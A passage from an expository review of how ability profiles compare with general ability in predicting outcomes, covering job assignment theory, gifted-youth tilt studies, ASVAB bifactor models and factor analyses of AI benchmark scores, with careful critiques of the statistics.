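Evidence on school subjects is mixed. Wee cites English studies in which, with general ability removed, verbal reasoning predicted examination results in French and numerical reasoning predicted results in mathematics. Her own structural equation model of the 219 German pupils' grades did not support the principle, although with three short tests and a small sample it could have missed a modest effect. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a 2024 study by Moritz Breit and colleagues, which found that specific abilities improved prediction more when they matched the outcome.

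The broadest test for jobs is again the meta-analysis by Nye and colleagues. They looked up each job's three most important requirements, mostly in a US government database of occupations, and recorded whether the ability in each study matched one of them. Correlations were 0.02 higher when the ability matched, and the difference was not significant. Murphy predicted something like this in 2009. Because of the positive manifold, people who do well on the matching tests also tend to do well on the others, so composites of different ASVAB subtests predict about equally well.

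Nye and colleagues reply that the outcomes in their studies were still too broad. Almost no one had measured, for example, how well accountants did the quantitative part of their work, so their analysis matched abilities to jobs but not to tasks. Researchers have therefore hardly tested its supporters' version of the principle on jobs. In the successful cases, the test also closely resembles the outcome, as with a language aptitude test and a grade in a language course. An employer could get much of the same information from a short trial lesson.

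### Assigning people among several jobs

An employer filling one vacancy needs to know who will do that job best. An army with thousands of recruits and many kinds of work also has to decide who does what, and a small difference in profile shape can be more useful for that decision.

Suppose person A would score 90 in the first of two jobs and 70 in the second, while person B would score 70 and 90. Both average 80, so a total score gives no reason to put either person in either job. Assigning them by profile produces a performance of 90 in each job, the reverse assignment produces 70, and random assignment produces 80 on average.

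The best way to assign people to jobs can involve giving a job to someone other than the person with the highest predicted score in it. Suppose C is predicted to score 90 in the first job and 85 in the second, while D is predicted to score 80 and 60. Putting C in the first job and D in the second gives a total of 150, while the reverse gives 165. The better assignment depends on the difference between each person's two predicted scores, which in turn depends on the person's profile and on how much each job draws on each ability.

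Hubert Brogden, an American army psychologist, worked out the mathematics in the 1950s. Joseph Zeidner, Cecil Johnson and Dora Scholarios developed it from about 1990 into what they called differential assignment theory. A simplified version shows why they disagreed with Ree and Earles about the importance of small increments. Measure performance in standard deviations, and split a person's predicted performance in each job into a general part, which is the same in every job, and a part specific to that job. Assume the specific parts are unrelated to one another. The variance of each specific part is then the ΔR² for that job, so its standard deviation is the square root of ΔR². The general part cannot affect the choice, because it is the same everywhere. If each person goes to the job where his or her specific part is highest, the average gain over random assignment is

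√ΔR² × c

where c is the expected value of the highest of several independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two jobs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

| ΔR² in each job | Two jobs | Five jobs | Ten jobs | Twenty jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

With ten jobs and a ΔR² of 0.02, assignment raises average performance by 0.22 standard deviations without rejecting anyone. That is enough to move a worker from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile. For comparison, an employer who rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants on a general test that correlates at 0.5 with performance gains about 0.17 standard deviations. Because the formula uses the square root of ΔR², an increment that looks negligible in a regression can still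 be worth having.

The table gives an upper limit, because real jobs do not each draw on a separate ability. If ten jobs depend on three or four broad abilities, many of the specific parts will be correlated and the gain will be smaller. If the extra ability matters equally in every job, there is no gain. For example, processing speed could add a respectable ΔR² in each job, but if it raised performance by the same amount in all of them, it would not help decide who should do which job. The relevant evidence is therefore how much the weights of the abilities differ between jobs, which a regression for a single job cannot show.

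In 1994 Scholarios, Johnson and Zeidner used US Army data to simulate assigning recruits to jobs. They compared batteries of the tests that best predicted performance in each job with batteries of the tests that best predicted how a person's performance would differ between jobs. The second kind led to better assignments. A battery that an employer has shortened to measure g efficiently is thus likely to be a poor tool for assigning people.

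Few civilian employers can use this result. To do so, an employer must decide where many people will work, have several kinds of vacancies at once, and have enough past data on each job to estimate separate weights. The armed forces meet all these conditions. Elsewhere, people mostly sort themselves through the subjects they study and the jobs they apply for.

### Tilt at thirteen and careers at forty

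The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed people who took the SAT, a college admissions test, at about age 12 or 13. Most American students take it at about 17, so it is hard enough to show differences in ability between young people who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 people who had tested in the top 1 per cent in ability more than 25 years earlier. They calculated each participant's level, the sum of the mathematical and verbal SAT scores, and tilt, the mathematical score minus the verbal one. Participants with a higher level had more accomplishments of all kinds, including doctorates, patents and publications, and tilt predicted the kind of accomplishment. Those with a mathematical tilt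 were more likely to gain science and engineering degrees, patents and scientific publications, while those with a verbal tilt were more likely to gain humanities degrees and publish literary work. The same contrast appeared among those with university posts.

Another study in the project included spatial ability, the skill of imagining how shapes look when turned or folded, which the SAT does not measure. In the late 1970s, 563 of the 13-year-olds, all from the top 0.5 per cent, had also taken spatial tests. More than thirty years later, Harrison Kell, Lubinski, Benbow and James Steiger grouped them by whether they had patents or refereed publications, and in what broad subject. The two SAT scores together accounted for 10.8 per cent of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6 per cent.

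This striking gain does not come from shape alone. Kell and colleagues added a test of spatial ability, which the first two scores had hardly covered, so the gain includes whatever spatial ability contributes to overall level. The result is better evidence for measuring another ability than for interpreting the pattern of scores a school already has.

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009) checked whether the results held outside the gifted group. They used Project Talent, which tested about 400,000 American high school students in 1960 and contacted them again eleven years after they finished school. Of those who had earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 45 per cent had scored in the top 4 per cent on spatial ability at school, and nearly 90 per cent in the top 23 per cent. Spatial ability was therefore important well below the top 1 per cent. These percentages also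 reflect level, since people with doctorates score highly on most tests. The evidence for shape comes from contrasts between fields. People in humanities occupations had scored higher on verbal tests than engineers had, although the engineers were stronger on other tests.

Students with a strong spatial tilt do not always go into science. In a 1998 study of the same data, Carol Gohm, Lloyd Humphreys and Grace Yao compared students in the top 1 per cent on spatial ability with students in the top 1 per cent on mathematics. Of the spatial group, 33 per cent ended their education after high school, against 7 per cent of the mathematical group. The spatial group also earned 13 per cent less and was five times as likely to enter labouring occupations. Gohm and colleagues suggested that such students are less interested in academic subjects and prefer to start work early. However, mathematics tests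 usually measure g more closely than spatial tests do, so part of the gap probably comes from general ability.

### Tilt outside the gifted samples

Thomas Coyle, a psychologist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, has extended the work on tilt to ordinary samples. He mostly used the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, in which two representative groups of young Americans took the ASVAB, one in 1980 and the other in the late 1990s. In 2014 he and his colleagues found that students with a mathematical tilt on the SAT or ACT admissions tests tended to choose degrees in science and technology, while those with a verbal tilt tended to choose the humanities. In 2018 and 2019 he added technical abilities such as electronics and mechanics. Higher technical scores predicted work in science and technology, and higher verbal scores predicted work in the humanities.

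Tilt scores are easy to misread. A mathematical score minus a verbal score correlates with mathematical ability because the mathematical score is part of it. If the two abilities correlate at 0.7, the difference between them correlates at 0.39 with the mathematical score, so finding that tilt "predicts" mathematical skill is not evidence that tilt matters. Edwards and DeYoung add that if one of the tests measures g better than the other, the tilt partly measures g. They also object that if people with a verbal tilt get more education, it is unclear whether verbal ability encourages study or mathematical ability draws people into work. Studies of tilt and education have disagreed. One found that English examinations predict college enrolment much better than mathematics examinations do, and another, from 2025, found that a mathematical tilt goes with more education and income.

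Edwards and DeYoung therefore replaced tilt with a bifactor model of the ten ASVAB subtests. They analysed 11,914 people from the first survey and 7,008 from the second, and estimated g and three specific abilities uncorrelated with it: speed, math-verbal (high for people better at mathematics than at verbal tests) and tech (electronics, mechanics, and knowledge of cars and tools). They then predicted each person's later education, income and occupational status, and concluded that specific abilities are 30 to 57 per cent as important as g.

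That figure is a ratio of correlations. Squaring their coefficients gives the shares of variance, which are the quantities that Ree and Earles reported.

| Survey and outcome | Variance explained by g | Variance explained by the three specific abilities | Ratio of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, education | 40% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 1979, income | 12% | 4% | 0.57 |
| 1979, occupational status | 28% | 4% | 0.40 |
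| 1997, education | 30% | 3% | 0.33 |
| 1997, income | 8% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 1997, occupational status | 22% | 2% | 0.30 |

A ΔR² of 0.01 to 0.04 is about what the Air Force researchers called "not much more than g". Edwards and DeYoung defend the ratio by arguing that squaring correlations exaggerates the differences between them. If g explains 36 per cent of the variance and specific abilities explain 4 per cent, the shares differ by a factor of nine, but the correlations, 0.6 and 0.2, differ by a factor of three. Both descriptions are correct, but raising R² from 0.40 to 0.44 reduces the typical error of a forecast by only about 3 per cent.

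Specific abilities mattered most for men's income, where the ratio was 0.81 in the first survey and 0.70 in the second. Higher tech ability went with higher income among men and lower income among women, and the two effects cancelled out in the whole sample. In both surveys, people with high tech ability had less education and lower-status jobs on average. The effects of speed and math-verbal ability differed between the surveys, possibly because the economy had changed or because the factor model did not capture the same abilities in both.

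Edwards and DeYoung also examined people's occupations about ten years into each survey. In the first survey, occupation accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in g and 10 per cent of the variance in tech ability. With 66 occupations and more than 8,000 people, chance alone would account for less than 1 per cent. Mechanics, construction workers and metal workers scored high on tech ability, while lawyers, teachers and religious workers scored low. Among men, the correlation between occupation and tech ability was about four-fifths as large as that between occupation and g.

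### Why shape predicts fields better than grades

The algebra of level and pattern explains much of the difference between predicting school achievement and predicting a field of study. Level dominates predictions of school achievement because more of any ability usually helps, but engineering and literature are different choices, not higher and lower scores on one scale. Suppose a model predicts the choice of engineering with a weight of 0.5 on mathematical ability and −0.5 on verbal ability. The weights sum to zero, so level contributes nothing and the prediction depends only on pattern. A student who scores 130 in mathematics and 110 in verbal ability then gets the same forecast as one who scores 150 and 130. Real choices depend partly on level, since engineers and lawyers both have above-average g, but much less than school marks do.

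Restricted range explains part of the result in the gifted samples, as it may for pupils of high IQ. In the three-ability example, among people whose average score is in the top 1 per cent, level gives an R² of only 0.08 and the pattern adds 0.06. The study also accepted children who did exceptionally well in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, so it included many with lopsided profiles whom selection by total score would have missed.

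Restricted range can't be the whole explanation. The occupational findings come from surveys of the general population, in which people vary widely in level, and technical ability still separated occupations two-thirds as strongly as g did. The kind of outcome also matters. Among the same people taking the same tests, specific abilities added only 1 to 4 points to the prediction of how much education, income or status they gained, but people in different kinds of work differed clearly in those abilities.

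Institutions also create some of the pattern. A 2024 study of Air Force jobs, which Edwards and DeYoung describe, found that people in weather forecasting and airfield management had high general scores relative to their technical ones, while aircraft mechanics showed the reverse. These differences arise in part because the Air Force assigns recruits to jobs partly by their subtest scores. Universities that require high mathematics scores for engineering courses have a similar effect.

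Interests are the main rival explanation. According to investment theory, which goes back to Raymond Cattell, people put time into what interests them and become better at it. A teenager who likes cars learns about engines, scores well on a test of car knowledge and later becomes a mechanic. The test score predicts the job, but the interest in cars led to both the score and the job. The tech factor is especially open to this objection because several of its subtests measure knowledge that people pick up from a hobby or a job.

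Edwards and DeYoung compared siblings in the first survey to narrow down the explanations. Siblings who differed in a specific ability also tended to differ in education, income or status, so a shared upbringing cannot explain everything. But siblings can also have different interests. Edwards and DeYoung also argue that people's later careers could not have affected scores from before the age of 23. However, some members of the first group were already in their twenties and working when they took the test, so a young mechanic might have learned the answers at work. The second group took it as teenagers, and tech ability still separated the occupations. This weakens the objection, but interests could still explain the result.

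Adolescents' interests help predict their field of study even after their abilities are taken into account. In 1999 John Achter, Lubinski and colleagues predicted the field in which 432 participants in the study of precocious youth took their degrees. Ability scores from age 13 explained about 10 per cent of the variance between fields, and a values questionnaire from the same age explained about another 13 percentage points. Achter and colleagues entered abilities first, so a school counsellor who already knows what a pupil enjoys would need the reverse analysis to learn how much the ability profile adds.

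## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

When all the tests in a battery correlate strongly, people differ mainly in overall level, and the shape of a profile can add little to a total score. The same is true of AI models and their benchmark scores. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how strongly these scores correlate, using the factor analysis that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. Most found one dominant factor, which often explained more of the variance than the one found in human tests. But part of this factor comes from influences that have no counterpart in a sample of children of the same age.

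In these analyses, AI models replace test-takers and benchmarks replace subtests. The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score in each cell, usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. Nearly all the models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in writing. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. A factor summarises how scores vary together across models, and researchers can calculate it without assuming that a model reasons as a person does.

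### From a table of scores to factors

The researcher rescales the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then correlates each pair of benchmarks across the models. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most between models, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each sum is its eigenvalue. Because each benchmark contributes a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

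Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects;
- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems at primary school level;
- MATH, competition mathematics;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions.

The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, so the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical for human test batteries.

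Factor analysis estimates a separate error term for each benchmark, which can absorb quirks such as an unusual prompt or answer format. Principal component analysis, by contrast, in effect assumes that no variance is specific to a single benchmark, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford.

The choice affects the percentages. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, a single factor explains a share r of the total variance, while the first principal component explains

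r + (1 − r)/k

With four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain 25 per cent of the total variance even in an unlimited number of models. Some researchers also report the first factor's percentage of the shared variance, which excludes variance specific to single benchmarks. If all the factors together explain 80 per cent of the total variance and the first accounts for 72 per cent of that, the first explains about 58 per cent of the total.

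Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a useful factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark does. Another rule adds factors until together they explain a fixed share of the variance. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those expected by chance. Krakauer's version shuffles each benchmark's scores separately, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, then recalculates the eigenvalues. It repeats this 10,000 times and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95 per cent of the corresponding shuffled ones.

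The rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree. Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second eigenvalue of 1.49, which passes Kaiser's rule. But the 95th percentile for second eigenvalues from shuffled data was 1.92, so the second factor failed parallel analysis.

### How many factors researchers have found

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first analysis of this kind in 2023. They used scores for 29 language models on 34 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, and kept three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance, 33 per cent. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few models.

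David Ilić and Gilles Gignac followed in 2024 with a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They had hoped to find the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but no factor model based on those abilities fitted acceptably. The factor model that fitted had a general factor, on which all 12 benchmarks loaded, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac proposed calling such scores achievement rather than intelligence, since they reflect learned knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

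Later studies have found a dominant factor in other samples. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. He kept five factors, the first of which explained 72 per cent of the shared variance. The first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of 19, or about 62 per cent of the total variance.

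Maimon and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. They named the factors with the help of two language models. Tasks that look alike can belong to different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering tasks, but TriviaQA loaded mainly on document comprehension and GPQA on graduate-level reasoning.

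Part of the contradiction comes from how researchers describe factors. Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.80, two mathematics benchmarks also correlate at 0.80, and each coding benchmark correlates at 0.48 with each mathematics one. Three descriptions fit these correlations exactly:

- One general factor has a loading of 0.8 on all four benchmarks and accounts for 80 per cent of the shared variance. A second factor, with loadings of 0.4 on coding and −0.4 on mathematics, accounts for the rest.
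- Two uncorrelated skills each account for half of the shared variance. Each has a loading of 0.85 on its own pair of benchmarks and 0.28 on the other pair.
- Two skills each have a loading of 0.89 on their own pair and none on the other, and the skills correlate at 0.60.

Moving between such descriptions is called rotation. Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated skills, as in the second description. That assumption spreads a general dimension across the skills, so their result is compatible with a large general factor.

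The choice of eight factors is also uncertain. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a target of explaining 85 per cent of the variance. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would give about 17 eigenvalues above 1. A strong general factor lowers that number, but chance can still push the eigenvalues of weak factors above 1. The strongest loading on the "social and ethical judgment" factor was only 0.38, so the factor explained about 14 per cent of the variance in the task it matched best.

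Maimon and colleagues responded to such doubts by testing whether their factors were stable. All eight reappeared when they removed a random 30 per cent of the models, and removing any one task hardly changed them. This shows that no single model or task created the factors. However, each reduced sample kept 70 per cent of the original models, so it would also have reproduced many patterns that arose by chance.

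| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 3 | Largest factor: 33% of shared |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | General factor: 66% of total |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Largest factor: 72% of shared |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | All eight together: about 85% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Single factor: 75% of total |
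| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | First component: 90% of total |

### Release date

Older children know more words and calculate and reason better than younger ones. If psychologists correlated the raw scores of children aged 6 to 16, age alone would produce a large general factor. Intelligence tests are scored by age, which prevents this. Benchmark scores have no such adjustment, so a table that includes models from 2023 and 2025 mixes differences between models released at the same time with two years of progress.

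If release date explained 60 per cent of the variance in each of two benchmarks, the benchmarks would correlate at 0.60 even if the two scores were unrelated among models released on the same day. In Krakauer's data, release date explained 47 per cent of the variance in GSM8K and 72 per cent in GPQA Diamond. Scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH.

Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and parallel analysis again supported only one factor. All ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

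Whether to remove the trend depends on the comparison. Someone deciding whether to replace a 2023 model with a current one needs the full difference, including general progress, while a choice between two current models calls for the adjusted figure, because both have benefited from that progress. Zhu's prediction test, described in the next section, also adjusts for release date.

### Size

Language models improve predictably with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more training text and more computation, so a model's size affects most of its scores at once. Burnell and colleagues found that their comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained about 25 per cent of the variance in their general factor.

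Kearns measured how much of the correlation between subtasks depends on model size. The models in his sample ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each subtask he fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and rises with the logarithm of size. Size explained from 12 per cent of the variance in scores (on a puzzle about who is lying) to 52 per cent (on judging humorous edits of names). He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which is 49 per cent of the total variance.

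Model size explained less than half (47 per cent) of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor, so his results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. The average correlation of 0.48 is close to the 0.5 assumed for human abilities in the three-ability example, where level outweighed pattern.

Kearns's other evidence is that the dominant factor disappeared in his preferred analysis, which included size as a predictor. The three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But in this analysis he also transformed the scores so that they could follow S-shaped curves. The transformation alone, without size, gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the dominant factor broke up because of the transformation, not the adjustment for size. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general dimension could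 remain in the correlations between them.

If larger models are better at most tasks because they can store more knowledge and carry out longer chains of reasoning, then size causes general ability, and adjusting for size removes some of what the factor measures. The adjustment does show how models of equal size compare, which is useful to someone whose hardware limits the choice. The developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers cannot make the same adjustment for those models.

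### Training data, families and known tests

Psychologists usually try to test a representative sample of people who have not studied the questions. Samples of AI models don't meet this standard in several ways, even when the models are the same age and size.

Many models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer notes that positive correlations between benchmark scores could come from this shared data rather than from a shared mechanism. For example, a model trained on a cleaner or larger collection may know more law, history and biology, much as a child at a good school does well in several subjects. As with human g, finding a general factor does not show what causes it.

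Developers also build models in families. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. Correlations between scores in the 56 subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. But only about 2 per cent of the models came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were variants made by other users, for example by training an existing model further or merging models. Most derived from a small set of closely related base models.

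Variants of one base model tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so counting each as an independent observation greatly overstates the evidence. Shared ancestry can also distort the factors. If a base model is unusually good at law, its variants inherit that strength, and enough of them in the sample can produce a factor that looks like a legal ability. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by removing near-duplicates, although their 591 models still included related ones.

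Finally, developers know the tests in advance and train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Kearns points out that companies may also release only the models that scored well in internal tests. Training data can contain the test questions, which lets a model answer from memory. These influences could strengthen or weaken the general factor. If most developers prepare for the same benchmarks, and some do so more thoroughly than others, scores on those benchmarks will rise together and strengthen the factor. A developer that concentrates on one kind of benchmark creates a peak in its models' profiles, which weakens the factor.

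### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew until early 2024 and has since declined as developers specialised. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, mostly from company reports, but only 42 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. He grouped the models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) and, where possible, a fifth.

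| Period | Models | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

The fall in the first component's share of variance from 92 to 64 per cent is very weak evidence. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would produce a first component of about 60 per cent on average. When Krakauer shuffled the data for seven models, the 95 per cent limit for chance was 64 per cent, and it would be higher with four. He acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period and calls its second factor suggestive.

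Krakauer relies more on the drop from 92 to 77 per cent on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. He argues that progress over time cannot explain the drop because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year, so part of the 92 per cent may come from the trend he removed elsewhere. The samples are also small. If two benchmarks truly correlate at 0.80, samples of seven models will often give correlations anywhere from 0.1 to 0.97. Averaging ten pairs of benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, but the pairs share the same seven models and five benchmarks, so their errors tend to be correlated.

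Even a real drop could be due to benchmark saturation rather than specialisation. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, so more models were approaching the maximum on some benchmarks. When most models score above 90 per cent on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so correlations fall. Selecting pupils with high IQs weakens the correlations between their test scores in a similar way. Krakauer discusses saturation as a problem for comparing periods but does not adjust for it.

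The first component's share of the variance declined little when he pooled the models, adding them one at a time in order of release. On four benchmarks it stayed above 90 per cent, peaking at 95.5 per cent and ending at 93.3. He attributes this stability to the early models, which dominate the pooled sample. He also reports that the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the five-benchmark analysis, and he interprets this as a change in what general intelligence means for AI. But two sets of loadings that differ by 6.4 degrees are still nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

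These data are too limited to show a trend towards specialisation, though developers may well be specialising more. The highest scorers among the 19 models with complete scores were o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about the more capable models released since.

### The second component and "Claudiness"

Secondary factors describe how models of the same general ability differ. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2025 that the second component of Epoch's benchmark scores distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from others, and he called it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

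Another Epoch AI study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), fits this description using a different method. It gives each of 179 models one number for capability and each of 38 benchmarks one for difficulty. A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends only on the gap between these two numbers and on a slope for that benchmark. The predicted score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty and approaches 0 or 100 per cent as the gap widens. Epoch uses the same approach for its overall index.

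On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this single number explained 71 per cent of the variance on average. The errors varied systematically by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different purposes.

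"Claudiness" resembles a mathematical or verbal tilt in people but probably has a different origin. A person's tilt develops over years of schooling and interests, whereas a company can decide to train its next model on more code. The component may also reflect one developer's priorities more than a general feature of AI models. If Anthropic changed those priorities, or other companies copied them, the component could disappear even if the relationship between coding and vision stayed the same.

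Krakauer's second component accounted for 7 per cent of the variance. It separated GSM8K and HumanEval, which he describes as procedural tasks, from MATH and GPQA Diamond, which require longer reasoning. The first two are also much easier. An easy benchmark separates weak models from average ones, and a hard benchmark separates good models from excellent ones, so two benchmarks of similar difficulty correlate more closely even when they test different skills. Kearns interprets his three main factors as simple counting and parsing, intuition about meaning, and reasoning in several steps. These factors may also reflect differences in difficulty, since each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

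Krakauer also examined the correlations that remain after removing the first component. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He concluded that beneath the general factor, greater capability in one area trades off against capability in another. But the negative average follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence of a trade-off. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Deviations from an average must sum to zero, which forces the average correlation among the five benchmarks to about −0.25. The same happens with a child's ipsative scores. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, since MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated at 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53.

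Psychologists take the broad human abilities seriously mainly because the same ones appear in different test batteries. The secondary factors found for AI models have not yet recurred like this. They vary with the benchmarks, the sample of models and the method.

### What a dominant factor implies about peaks and dips

When one factor dominates, models differ more in level than in shape, but the remaining differences can still be large. Suppose a general factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in a benchmark's scores, as in the 156-model study, and those scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Scores would still have a standard deviation of 10 points among models with the same general ability, and two such models would commonly differ by about 14 points.

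Little of that would be random error. A model that answers 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions. Differences between a child's subtest scores are much less reliable, because each subtest is short and the child cannot retake it hundreds of times. But a repeatable deviation on one benchmark may come from an odd answer format or leaked questions instead of a skill, in which case it would not carry over to similar tasks.

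The general factor can explain most of the variance across a leaderboard of thousands of models but little of it among the few at the top, which are closer in general ability. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' analysis lay within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4, from March 2023, was about one unit below the leader. If the standard deviation of general ability among the models being compared is a quarter of that in the full sample, and other variation is unchanged, the factor's share of the variance falls from 75 to 16 per cent.

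The results of a factor analysis also depend on which benchmarks it includes. A battery with few visual tasks cannot show whether visual skill is separate, just as the Air Force's test battery could not reveal abilities it hardly measured. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a Raven's matrices test, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, and gave it to ten models as images. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which were mostly text-based. With ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

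A dominant factor also does not determine how much a criterion depends on profile shape. By the level-and-pattern identity, this dependence is set by whether the criterion weights the abilities unequally, and a factor analysis of benchmark scores does not include a criterion.

Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with one outside criterion, ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Among the 13 models with both kinds of score, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.86 for a plain average of the 44 task scores. General language understanding and specialist knowledge had strong positive correlations with the ratings, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning had weak ones. The shape of a profile can improve prediction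 only if skills differ in how they relate to the outcome, as they did here, but 13 models are too few to estimate eight separate weights.

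## Predicting an AI model's results on tests left out of the analysis

Factor analyses don't include an outside outcome to predict. Researchers can add one by setting a benchmark aside and predicting models' scores on it from their scores on the others. If several factor scores predict better than one overall index, the shape of a model's profile contains information that the index misses. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made this comparison on recent models and found a small gain. For benchmarks that imitate paid work, an average of the other benchmarks explained about 77 per cent of the variance in scores, and three factor scores explained about 81 per cent.

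### Forecasts from one number or a few components

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto published *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few components, which increased linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. They used these components to predict scores on more complex tasks, including some where the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools.

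Ho and colleagues did something similar with a single number, using their estimate of each model's capability to predict its time horizon, as measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and predicted the logarithm of the time horizon for the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. However, the models came from several years in which capability and time horizons both rose steeply, so the result is weak evidence about which of two models released in the same month would have the longer time horizon. Because the analysis used only one number, it also cannot show whether a second would have helped.

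### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

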